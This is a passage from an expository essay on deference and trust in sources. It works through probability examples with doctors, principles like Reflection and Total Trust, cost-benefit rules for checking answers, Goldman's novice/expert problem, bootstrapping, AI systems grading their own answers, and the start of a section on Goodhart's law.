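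In 100 cases, both will be right in 63, the cardiologist alone in 27, the junior doctor alone in 7, and neither in 3. They agree in 66 cases, and the shared answer is right in 63 of those. They disagree in 34, and the cardiologist is right in 27 of those. The junior doctor should therefore always give the cardiologist's answer, but with a credence of about 95% when they agree and 79% when they don't. This partly supports both sides of the dispute over preemption, since the junior doctor's own judgment affects the confidence but not the answer.

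Odds make it easy to combine opinions. An independent opinion that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds on its answer by 9, and one that is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 7/3. Two junior doctors who both disagree with the cardiologist multiply the odds the other way by about 5.4, less than the cardiologist's 9. Three multiply them by about 12.7, so their answer should then be preferred to the cardiologist's.

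All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the junior doctor trained under this cardiologist and makes every mistake the cardiologist makes, plus another 20 in every 100 cases. Their success rates are still 90% and 70%, but they now agree in 80 cases and are right in 70 of them. An answer they share is therefore 87.5% likely to be right, slightly below the 90% the junior doctor would have given the cardiologist's answer before comparing it with their own.

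### When one of the two adds nothing

Now go back to independent errors, and suppose the junior doctor tells the cardiologist what the examination found. The cardiologist weighs this correctly together with the tracing and replies with a probability, which will be 95% if the findings fit the tracing and 79% if they don't. The junior doctor has nothing left to add. Counting the findings a second time would push the 95% up to 98% and the 79% down to 62%, and both of those figures are wrong. In the language of probability, the cardiologist's credence *screens off* the findings:

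Pr(dangerous | cardiologist's credence, findings) = Pr(dangerous | cardiologist's credence)

This works only if the cardiologist gives a probability. In this example the tracing always outweighs the examination, so the examination findings never change the cardiologist's yes or no. A junior doctor who hears only "yes" still has to work out whether that means 95% or 79%, even though the cardiologist has used all the evidence.

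If the authority hasn't seen your evidence, the philosopher Adam Elga advises you to believe what the authority would believe after seeing it. That can be hard to work out. For example, an amateur detective who finds a clue the police missed may think it points to the butler, when the chief inspector would see that it completes the case against the gardener.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, made the converse point, that argument screens off authority. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they give no reasons, you should believe the geologist much more readily. But if both then present full technical cases, the cases are equally good and the references check out, the geologist's fame should count for very little. Yudkowsky explains this by the order of causes. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments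 for it, and the arguments produce the expert's belief. The expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist, so someone who has already inspected the arguments learns almost nothing more from it:

Pr(true | argument, expert's belief) = Pr(true | argument)

The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who knows only that an expert believes a claim can still learn a lot from hearing why.

Yudkowsky grants that the screening is never complete in practice. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuition from thirty years of work. The listener must also be able to follow the argument, and people often overestimate how well they understand technical subjects. For example, a patient who agrees with a cardiologist's explanation of an electrocardiogram is still mostly trusting the cardiologist.

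### Experts who doubt themselves

The junior doctor knew how reliable the cardiologist was. The traditional principle of deference in probability theory, called Reflection, skips that calculation and has you copy the expert. If π stands for your credences, P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of credences, then:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

So if the forecaster you defer to says there's a 70% chance of rain, you should be 70% confident of rain.

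Reflection, the principle that you should adopt the expert's probability once you learn it, fails for experts who aren't sure they are the expert. Suppose a hospital has two cardiologists, Avery and Blake. One of them, "the expert", is better at reading tracings, but nobody knows which. Avery is 90% confident that it's Avery, Blake is 80% confident that it's Blake, and the hospital's manager is 50-50. The manager then learns that the expert is 90% confident in Avery. Only Avery has that opinion, so the expert must be Avery, and the manager should be certain of it. But Reflection requires 90% confidence. No coherent set of probabilities can meet that requirement, because the probability that Avery is the expert, given that Avery is the expert, is 1.

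Under New Reflection, a popular repair, you adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. This fixes the problem with Avery, who would then be certain too. But *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the repair is far too permissive. Suppose Avery and Blake are each 80% confident that the other is the expert. Either would become certain of the truth on learning that they were the expert themselves, so the manager can satisfy New Reflection. But whoever the expert is currently thinks the wrong answer is 80% likely. If the manager let the expert bet at even odds on the manager's behalf about who the expert is, the manager would lose every time.

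Their own principle, Total Trust, concerns estimates of any quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet. If you learn that the expert's estimate of X is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t* as well:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*, for every X and every *t*

Here E_π is your estimate and E(X) is the expert's. The manager passes this test in the original case, where Avery and Blake each favour themselves. The manager becomes certain of Avery on learning that the expert is at least 90% confident in Avery, and certain of Blake on learning that the expert is at least 80% confident in Blake, so the manager's confidence exceeds the threshold both times. Both candidates are at least 20% confident in Avery, so learning that the expert is at least 20% confident in Avery leaves the manager at 50%, which is still above 20%. There are only two possibilities, so estimates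 of every other quantity rise or fall in step with the probability of Avery, and no further cases need checking.

Dorst and colleagues also worked out which self-doubting experts anyone could totally trust. Each candidate's opinion has to be a weighted average of the other candidates' opinions and the opinion that candidate would hold after learning that they were the expert. For example, Avery can be 90% confident of being the expert when Blake is 20% confident in Avery, because 90% is an average of 100% and 20% with weights of 7/8 and 1/8. If Avery were only 20% confident and Blake were 80% confident in Avery, Avery wouldn't qualify, because any average of 100% and 80% is at least 80%.

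### Letting someone else decide

Total Trust is equivalent to a much more practical test of whether you would let the expert make any decision for you, using their probabilities and your preferences.

Suppose the manager has to bet a dollar at even odds on whether the expert is Avery or Blake. Alone, the manager breaks even on average. The expert would always win, since Avery would bet on Avery and Blake on Blake. Now suppose the manager can accept or decline a bet that pays $3 if the expert is Avery and loses $1 if it is Blake. The manager would accept and gain $1 on average. The expert would accept only if they were Avery, and so gain $1.50 on average. On some other bets the manager and the expert would make the same choice, but the manager never expects to do better by choosing alone.

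The manager also expects the expert to be more accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the squared difference between a credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The manager's credence of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The expert's score is 0.01 if Avery is the expert and 0.04 if Blake is.

Dorst and colleagues prove that you prefer to use someone's probabilities for every decision if and only if you expect their estimates to be more accurate than yours for every quantity and on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The preference implies the expectation because choosing a credence is itself a decision, with accuracy as the payoff. An expert making that decision for you would choose their own credence, since on any reasonable measure people expect their own credences to score best. So if you would let them make all your decisions, you must expect their credences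 to be more accurate. The converse holds because an accuracy measure behaves like a bundle of bets at different odds, and different measures give more weight to different odds. If you expect the expert to do better on every measure, there can't be any odds at which you expect to do better yourself.

The words "every measure" matter, as the opening case shows. The cardiologist has a much better Brier score than the junior doctor, 0.09 against 0.21. But suppose a treatment does 85 units of good if the rhythm is dangerous and 15 units of harm if it isn't, so it's worth giving whenever the chance of danger is above 15%. Take 100 patients whom the junior doctor thinks are in danger, of whom 70 really are. The junior doctor would treat them all, for a net benefit of 5,500 units. The cardiologist, going by the tracing alone, would treat 63 of the 70 and 3 of the other 30, for a net benefit of 5,310.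 The junior doctor should either keep this decision or tell the cardiologist about the examination before deferring. The cardiologist would then put the chance of danger at 21% in the cases where the two disagree, and so would treat those patients too.

So you can be right to accept someone's answer to a question without being right to let them make every decision that depends on it. Even trusting their probability for every yes-or-no question isn't enough to justify that. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a case with three possibilities in which a person trusts an expert this much, but the expert is certain to accept a gamble that the person expects to lose money on. The gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, and the person expects an average loss of 0.26.

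Your own opinion can also be useful when you have Total Trust in a source. In *local trust*, a blog post on this theory, a forecaster called Alice only ever gives the chance of rain as 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. You have noticed that when she says 75%, it rains only 70% of the time. You'd still rather let her place your bets than place them without hearing her forecast. She would accept some slightly bad bets on her 75% days, such as one that needs a 72% chance of rain to break even, but she would also accept them on her 100% days, when the gains would more than cover the losses. The best policy is to hear her forecast and correct it before betting.

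### Uncertainty about who the authority is

People are rarely certain that someone is better placed than they are. For these cases the philosopher Bokros proposes weighted deference. If *q* is the claim that the other person is better placed than you on the question, then:

new credence = (their credence × your credence in *q*) + (your old credence × your credence in not-*q*)

Suppose a patient is 60% confident that the extra heartbeats are harmless, the cardiologist is 95% confident, and the patient is 90% sure that the cardiologist is better placed to judge. The patient's new confidence is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 91.5%. A patient who was completely sure about the cardiologist would adopt the 95%. Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is right in nearly all cases, because complete certainty of that kind is hardly ever reasonable. Bokros also concludes that the layperson's own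 opinion should usually make very little difference.

Agreement made the junior doctor more confident than either party had been. The rule can never do this because it takes an average, so Bokros restricts it to people who have no evidence that the authority lacks.

The weight you give an authority also has to depend on what the authority has just said. If the patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills was 99% sure that the doctor knows best, but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take so many, Bokros suggests giving up the weaker belief, the one about the doctor. On this account, the duty to defer is conditional. You can comply by accepting the verdict or, if you have good grounds, by withdrawing your judgement that the person is better placed than you.

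### When a check pays for itself

The junior doctor's opinion never changed the answer in the opening case, but it can still show whether a further test is worth paying for. A simple rule is to verify a claim when:

probability of error × chance of detection × loss from an error > cost of the check

The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Suppose a wrong answer costs $2,000, and a further test costs $150 and detects 80% of errors. The cardiologist is wrong 10% of the time, so the test saves 0.1 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $160 and is just worth doing. With a source that is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the same test saves only $1.60. It would be worth doing only if a wrong answer cost more than $187,500.

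If nothing distinguishes one case from another, the rule gives the same result for all, so you should check everything or nothing. The statistician W. E. Deming derived such a criterion for inspecting manufactured parts. Papadakis, who worked in industrial quality control, describes manufacturing cases where inspecting every part saved money. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but in several of these cases that didn't happen for a long time.

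The junior doctor's opinion does help identify the cases where the cardiologist is more likely to be wrong. When the two agree, the cardiologist is wrong 4.5% of the time, and the test saves only $73. When they disagree, the cardiologist is wrong 21% of the time, and the test saves $329. The table compares three policies over 100 patients.

| Policy | Cost of tests | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
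|---|---|---|---|
| Never test | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Always test | $15,000 | $4,000 | $19,000 |
| Test only after a disagreement | $5,100 | $8,800 | $13,900 |

An opinion that should never overrule the cardiologist is therefore worth a good deal as a guide to when to check.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a general policy for combining a cheap check, which gives a probability *w* that an answer is right, with an expensive one that settles the matter. Suppose the expensive check costs 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer costs *a*, and rejecting a right one costs *b*. Accepting an answer then has an expected cost of *a*(1 − *w*) and rejecting it has an expected cost of *bw*, so the expensive check is worth using when both are above 1. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 5, the policy is to accept answers that are more than 95% likely to be right, reject those that are less than 20%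 likely, and use the expensive check for those in between.

### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that a check never rejects a correct answer. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) counts errors of both kinds, and false alarms matter most when the source is very reliable. Suppose the $150 test also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct answers. When the test is used on the cardiologist's answers, 64% of its alarms are real. When it is used on the source that is wrong once in 1,000 answers, fewer than 2% are real, so someone who always believed the test over that source would do far more harm than good.

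Catching an error is also worth less when the correction might fail or costs money. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system, may check the result, and redoes the task after finding a mistake. In this version of the rule, the gain from catching an error depends on the chance that the worker then gets the task right and on the cost of redoing it. If the doctors who redo the diagnosis succeed 75% of the time, and the work costs $200, catching one of the cardiologist's errors is worth $1,300 instead of $2,000. The test then saves $104, which is less than its price, though it would still be worth its price after a disagreement.

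Small differences in skill can therefore produce large differences in behaviour. Under the simple rule, a doctor who detects 80% of errors should check all of the cardiologist's answers, while one who detects 74% should check none. Huang and colleagues find sudden switches like this throughout their model, without having to assume that anyone is lazy or biased.

Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on who bears the loss. A worker who would bear a tenth of the $2,000 loss gains only $16 from a check that saves the hospital $160, and will reasonably skip it if the $150 cost is their own time. If 1,000 people rely on the same answer from the very reliable source, a single check saves them $1,600 in total. The publisher of a table of drug doses should therefore check entries that no individual reader has reason to check.

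The most serious omission is that the error rate is an estimate, and it becomes outdated. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that an AI system's accuracy usually has to be estimated from cases where people have verified the right answer. If the source is good, you need many such cases. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, you would need about 3,000 checked answers without a mistake, all to questions like the ones you're asking now. Once you have that evidence, under the rule, you stop checking. If an update then makes the source wrong once in 10 answers, a check is worth $160 again, but you will still value it at $1.60 based on the old error rate.

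A check's known detection rate can become outdated in the same way. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a chain of AI agents that can use a cheap automated test or a more expensive independent reviewer. The test sometimes deteriorates, and the agents can't observe this directly. In the hospital example, a test whose detection rate had fallen from 80% to 20% would save only $40 and no longer be worth its $150 price, even if the cardiologist made as many mistakes as before. A reviewer who charged $155 and still caught 80% of errors would be worth hiring. In the model, as evidence of deterioration builds up, the best choice changes from the cheap test to a more robust check or, if that is too expensive, to no check.

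Anand and Singh assume that this evidence arrives whichever check the agents choose, so the agents never need to run a check just to learn something. But most people who rely on a source learn how good it is mainly by checking its answers. Each check therefore also improves the estimates behind every later decision, a benefit the inequality omits. Checking may also deter a dishonest source, which the inequality leaves out by treating the error rate as fixed. Deming's criterion similarly assumes that the factory monitors its process continuously and that no parts come from a batch made while the process was out of control. A factory that stops inspecting parts can still detect changes from its control charts, but a patient who stops double-checking a chatbot has no such warning unless someone else keeps testing the current version on similar questions.

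## How to judge a source whose claims one cannot check

How much a patient should defer to a cardiologist depends on how often the cardiologist is right, and patients rarely know how often that is. Suppose two cardiologists, Carter and Diaz, look at the same heart tracing. Carter thinks the extra beats are harmless, and Diaz thinks they come from early heart disease. The patient can't read the tracing, and "defer to the expert" doesn't help them choose between the two.

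In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Reid's entitlement to believe what people say doesn't solve it, because it would entitle the patient to believe both doctors, who contradict each other. Goldman compares the patient to a juror who didn't see the crime and has heard two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and had good eyesight. Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a novice judge experts: the arguments they give, agreement by other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), interests and biases, and track records.

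### Arguments, credentials and interests

If two doctors, Carter and Diaz, argue in front of a patient, much of what they say will be *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice can't judge. But the patient can still see who answers whom. If Diaz rebuts each of Carter's points and Carter never rebuts any of Diaz's, Goldman takes this as some sign that Diaz knows more. A patient who relies on this sign infers from how the doctors argue that Diaz has more expertise, and from that expertise that Diaz's diagnosis is correct, without following the medical argument itself.

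Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks well-prepared debaters will outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also good debaters. Debating well is an even weaker sign of expertise in a chatbot, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection.

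A source's failure to answer an objection at all is more informative. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, imagines someone who says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person just repeats the claim. Anyone can see that this isn't an answer. But if the person had said that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have had the form of an answer, and a layperson might not have known it was false.

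Credentials are easy to look up. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, since those who award a degree declare that the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the certifiers' own knowledge, and a diploma in astrology shows only that other astrologers approve. Credentials also rarely settle a public dispute, because both sides usually have them. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who allied himself with the campaign against climate science. When patients choose doctors by their credentials, people also have a reason to acquire the credentials without the skill.

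A patient can sometimes find out that the doctor recommending a treatment owns a share in the clinic that would provide it. Suppose a company pays a consultant who calls safe drugs safe 95% of the time and unsafe drugs safe 80% of the time. The consultant's calling a drug safe multiplies the odds that it is safe by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while calling it unsafe multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.20/0.05, or 4. A patient won't know such figures, but can still give more weight to advice that costs the adviser money.

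Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might come from companies choosing to study their most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't show how much money distorted the results.

Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, or when we don't know which ones are, and suggests that this is our usual situation. For example, people who reject climate science point out that climate scientists depend on grants. The usual reply is that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that overturning it would take years of work and the help of many laboratories, which would be hard to get for a project that goes against prevailing opinion. He doesn't think climate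 scientists are as compromised as the industry's allies, but he thinks an outsider who is honestly unsure can't measure the difference. A bias shared by a whole field is worse, because a patient who consults a second doctor will meet the same bias.

### When agreement adds nothing

Suppose a third cardiologist, Evans, sides with Carter. Whether this should reassure the patient depends on how Evans reached that opinion. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim *H* is true, divided by how probable it is if *H* is false. Learning the evidence multiplies the odds on *H* by this ratio. For two doctors who both assert *H*, the ratio is:

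[Pr(Carter says *H* | *H*) / Pr(Carter says *H* | not-*H*)] × [Pr(Evans agrees | Carter says *H*, and *H*) / Pr(Evans agrees | Carter says *H*, and not-*H*)]

The first bracket measures how much Carter's word alone supports the claim, and the second measures how much Evans's agreement adds. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If Evans follows Carter in this way, Evans is exactly as reliable as Carter but is certain to agree whether Carter is right or wrong. The second bracket is therefore 1/1, and Evans's agreement doesn't change the odds.

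A less devoted follower's agreement also adds no evidence if it doesn't depend on whether Carter is right. If Evans agrees with Carter 40% of the time either way, the second bracket is 0.4/0.4, or 1. Evans's agreement is evidence only if Evans is more likely to agree when Carter is right than when Carter is wrong.

Suppose Carter and Evans are each right 90% of the time when they judge for themselves, and *H* starts out 50% likely. If Carter says *H* is true, it becomes 90% likely. The table shows how Evans's agreement changes that probability.

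| How Evans decides | Agrees if Carter is right | Agrees if Carter is wrong | Multiplies the odds by | Probability of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 90% | 10% | 9 | 98.8% |
| Copies Carter in half of cases | 95% | 55% | 1.7 | 94.0% |
| Copies Carter in nine cases out of ten | 99% | 91% | 1.1 | 90.7% |
| Always copies Carter | 100% | 100% | 1 | 90.0% |

Evans can be partly independent without running a separate test. Goldman describes someone who might have caught a colleague's mistake because they listen to the colleague's reasons, look for objections the colleague never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail.

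A patient who only counts the doctors on each side can therefore be misled. If ten doctors repeat Carter's opinion, the eleven together multiply the odds on *H* by only 9. Two independent doctors on the other side multiply the odds against *H* by 81, so the patient should side with the two. Experts are also less often completely independent than they seem. Goldman notes that two experts in the same field have often learned from the same people, even when neither has influenced the other directly.

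In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that agreement without independence isn't always worthless, and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can matter if the patient doesn't know how good Carter is. Suppose Carter is equally likely to be a good cardiologist, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. Carter's word then makes *H* 70% likely. Evans hasn't seen the tracing but knows the local cardiologists, and would repeat a good one's verdict 80% of the time and a poor one's 20% of the time. If Evans repeats Carter's verdict, *H* becomes 82% likely, because Evans's choice is evidence that Carter is good. Goldman's formula allows for this, since Evans is more likely to agree when Carter is right than when Carter is wrong. So people who only repeat an expert can still add evidence if they chose that expert with care.

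Outsiders can't easily tell how much experts have copied one another. Opponents of climate science often say the scientific consensus is groupthink. Levy points out that scientists have to depend on each other, as Hardwig's 99 physicists did, and that the right amount of dependence varies from field to field. Someone who thinks scientists should work everything out for themselves will mistake ordinary cooperation for corruption.

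### Predictions that anyone can confirm

Goldman thinks a source's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but it's unclear how a novice could assess that record, since a patient who can't tell whether a doctor is right today couldn't have told last year either.

Goldman's solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and not at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only have guessed whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that the person has some special knowledge. Similarly, a driver who has no idea why an engine won't start can tell whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it.

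Such tests are most convincing when a guess would probably fail. The chance of guessing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions correctly is one in 1,024, and the chance of guessing the dates of two events, each equally likely to fall on any day of the year, is about one in 133,000. But the novice also needs to know how many people tried. If 1,000 people guess at the ten questions, at least one will probably get them all right, and the novice may hear about no one else.

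A few tested experts can support trust in many others. If astronomers have proved themselves by predicting eclipses, it is reasonable to think that the people they train and recommend know astronomy too. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, trusts the licences of aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. Some fields have no such public test, but a field that has one relies on them. Nguyen can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers use it, and anyone can see that reactors work.

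Medicine is often harder to judge than astronomy. If the patient stays well, whichever advice they followed will seem to have been right, whether it was Carter's to do nothing or Diaz's to have treatment. In a similar example from Levy, new brakes that work well show that the mechanic can fit brakes, but not that the car needed them. To find out whether the advice was right, someone would have to compare many patients, or many drivers, who received different advice.

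Sometimes even experts can't agree on how a past prediction turned out. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. But there is also evidence that the overall death rate tends to fall in recessions. If researchers can't settle how a recession affected the death rate, a layperson can hardly use that effect to judge economists' predictions.

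### Anderson's procedure

Anderson is much more optimistic than Levy. She thinks that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to believe on a scientific question, by asking four things:

1. **Expertise.** Does the person work in the field? Anderson ranks people from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field. The weight they deserve rises steeply once they regularly publish research in it.
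2. **Honesty.** Does the person have a conflict of interest, or a history of faking data, quoting selectively or misrepresenting opponents?
3. **Responsibility.** Does the person answer to other experts, by sharing data, submitting work to peer review and responding to refutations?
4. **Consensus.** Do the trustworthy experts agree, according to surveys of experts, reviews of the literature or reports from scientific academies?

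If there is no consensus, laypeople should suspend judgment. If there is one, they should accept it, even if a handful of scientists dissent.

Anderson tried this on climate change, using only information near the top of a simple Google search. The Wikipedia article on global warming led to a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which put the chance that human activity had caused most of the warming at 90% or more. It also led to a survey of published papers, in which 75% accepted that humans were changing the climate, 25% took no position on recent change, and none rejected it. Anderson concludes that dissenters had either not submitted their views to peer review or failed to pass it.

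The procedure gives the right answer here and takes an afternoon. Many Americans nevertheless rejected that answer. Anderson blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings threaten one's values. On this view, people can judge experts well but often aren't inclined to.

Levy doubts that laypeople can identify trustworthy experts by looking at credentials, conflicts of interest and agreement among experts. People who reject climate science use the same criteria, he argues, but they rely on institutions they trust, some of which award their own prizes. They explain the lack of dissenting papers by saying that journals keep dissenters out. Refuting this requires judging whether the journals are fair, which takes knowledge of the field. Levy compares laypeople's judgments about experts to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert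 passes judgment on questions in someone else's field. If a virologist is unreliable about economics, a layperson who rules on a dispute among economists is likely to be no better.

According to Levy, people can use the criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources, but not to check whether that trust is well placed. The criteria help least when someone has no idea whom to trust or already trusts the wrong people.

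Johnny Brennan takes a position between Anderson and Levy. He suggests that novices should examine how they judge experts, as well as the experts themselves. He also points out that Anderson's ranking can easily go wrong. William Happer, who denies that humans are causing climate change, is a physicist, and Brennan asks how a novice could know that this makes him an outsider. Levy adds that climate science draws on physics, so being a physicist doesn't settle whether Happer is one. In a later reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Brennan agreed with two critics that even his reserved optimism about novices needed tempering.

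Levy's argument works well for long-running public controversies, but these are an unusual sample. As he says, disputes tend not to last when there is a track record that anyone can understand. The remaining disputes are those the criteria couldn't settle, so they show little about how often the criteria work. People use the criteria every day to avoid bad mechanics and unqualified doctors. Levy also seems too quick to compare all such judgments to trespassing, since a person can watch for an eclipse without having an opinion about astronomy.

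### When it takes an expert to find one

Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if only people with expertise in it can recognise expertise in it. Such a field has no test whose result an outsider can understand, such as whether a predicted eclipse occurs, and no field with such a test depends on it. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely examples. Great moral insight produces good moral advice, but someone with terrible moral judgment won't recognise the advice as good.

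The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are useless, since only people who already have moral expertise can find them, and those people don't need advice. Nguyen rejects this because expertise comes in degrees. A fairly good judge of moral questions may know someone who reaches the same conclusions faster, or who can help with a blind spot. People can even recognise a better judge than themselves. If an adviser keeps producing arguments you hadn't thought of, and on reflection you keep finding them better than your own, you have reason to think the adviser knows more than you do.

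All of these methods use your own judgment. If it is roughly sound, they will lead you to people who improve it, but if it is badly wrong, they will lead you to people who make it worse and whose agreement makes you more confident. For example, a racist who sincerely looks for the wisest available adviser will choose another racist. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and it can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

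Most medical questions aren't on an island, because outsiders can eventually see whether patients get better or worse. But a field can be close to one for years if its tests are slow or obscure. Nguyen calls such a field a cognitive swamp and suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example. The crash gave outsiders a result they could understand, but too late for them to choose better experts.

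### Sources that vouch for themselves

When outsiders can't test a source, its own claims are poor evidence that it is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, retells an example by Jonathan Vogel about a driver called Roxanne, who has no idea whether her fuel gauge works and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She reasons the same way the next day, when it reads "¼". After ten days she concludes that the gauge is reliable, because it has a perfect record. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*.

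Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a version about eyesight. To test your colour vision, you have a friend hold up coloured cards. The first looks red, so you believe it is red and score your vision as correct. You go through the whole pack this way and never record a mistake. Cohen points out that you could have predicted this result before seeing any cards, so it can't show that your colour vision is reliable.

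Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. Roxanne's gauge would get a perfect score whether it were reliable, stuck or wildly wrong, so the ratio is 1/1. The gauge is like the guru's follower, who agrees with the guru whatever the truth is.

It is hard to say which step of Roxanne's reasoning is wrong. If she may believe the gauge on the first day, she can deduce that it was right that day, and ten such days would normally be good evidence that it is reliable. Vogel suggests a rule against using a method to establish that the same method is reliable. Cohen replies that the rule as stated forbids more than Vogel intended. It would stop you from believing that the first card is red, since that belief also supports the conclusion. The final generalisation can't be the only mistake either, because Titelbaum describes a version that doesn't need one. In it, Roxanne already knows that the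 gauge is either reliable or anti-reliable, so a single reading that she counts as correct lets her deduce that it is reliable.

Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake was to trust the gauge on the first day. He argues that nobody is justified in trusting a source on any subject, including its own reliability, without some prior reason to think it reliable. This contradicts Reid, whose followers have to explain why someone may believe the gauge's fuel reading but not treat that reading as evidence that the gauge is reliable.

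William Alston was more tolerant of circular arguments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he thought a track-record argument for sense perception can justify its conclusion even though it relies on the senses, provided that we can be justified in believing our senses without first being justified in thinking them reliable. This is most plausible for the senses as a whole, because we have nothing else to check them against. Roxanne, however, could check her fuel gauge by putting a measured amount of fuel into an empty tank and comparing that amount with the reading.

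You shouldn't trust a source more just because you believed its earlier claims, even if you had good reason to believe them. Cohen discusses a case by Jonathan Weisberg in which Starla knows that a newspaper is reliable. She reads the first sentence, believes it, and counts it as another success for the paper. This shouldn't make her more confident in the second sentence, because she already expected the first to be true, whatever it said.

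A source's claim that it is reliable can be weak evidence that it is. In another of Barnett's examples, Raymond visits an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" All knights and knaves will say yes, as will half the fools. If the three types are equally common, a "yes" raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%, because it rules out the fools who would say no, though it doesn't rule out any knaves. Cohen similarly grants that the cards give you a little evidence about your colour vision, because the colours might have seemed unstable. But if red things always looked green to you, the test wouldn't reveal it.

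### Asking an AI system to grade itself

When someone asks a chatbot whether it is reliable, a modest reply is no better evidence than a boastful one, because a developer can train a chatbot to give either, whatever its actual error rate.

People can also ask the system, or a near-copy such as another version of the same model, to grade a particular answer. This is less obviously circular, because the grader can reject the answer. Its approval is evidence that an answer is right only if it approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, and a near-copy approves 95% of the right answers but also 90% of the wrong ones, because it usually makes the same mistakes. An approved answer is then about 81% likely to be right. If the grader approved only 20% of the wrong answers, the figure would be 95%.

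Both graders approve nearly all of the right answers, so a user who saw only right answers would think the graders equally good. They differ in how they treat wrong answers. Asking ten copies of a grader instead of one helps if its errors are random, because the copies will err on different answers. It doesn't help with an error that every copy makes, just as ten followers repeating a guru's claim add no evidence for it.

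A near-copy can still be a useful grader if it does something the original didn't. Evans could be partly independent of Carter by looking for objections that Carter had missed. Similarly, a copy may catch an error by looking up a reference or running a calculation with a separate program. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. For example, factoring a large number can be hard, but the system or the user can check the factors by multiplying them.

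To measure how reliable a grader's approval is, a tester has to give it answers whose correctness has been established without its help. These must include wrong answers that the original system actually gave. Invented mistakes may be ones that any grader would notice, whereas the system's own mistakes are the ones a near-copy is most likely to approve. If the tester uses the near-copy to decide which answers were wrong, its errors won't show up in the results, and it will get a perfect score for the same reason as Roxanne's gauge.

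## How signs of reliability fail when they become targets

Patients judge a cardiologist by credentials, reviews and recommendations. These are *proxies*, visible signs that people use in place of the reliability they can't see. A proxy can work well for years while nobody has much to gain from it. Once patients start choosing doctors by their reviews, doctors have a reason to collect good ones, and asking only happy patients for reviews is much easier than becoming a better cardiologist. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

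### From the money supply to university audits

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country chose the measure that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these measures had stopped tracking incomes steadily, and the problem seemed worst in the ones the banks had chosen. In July of that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

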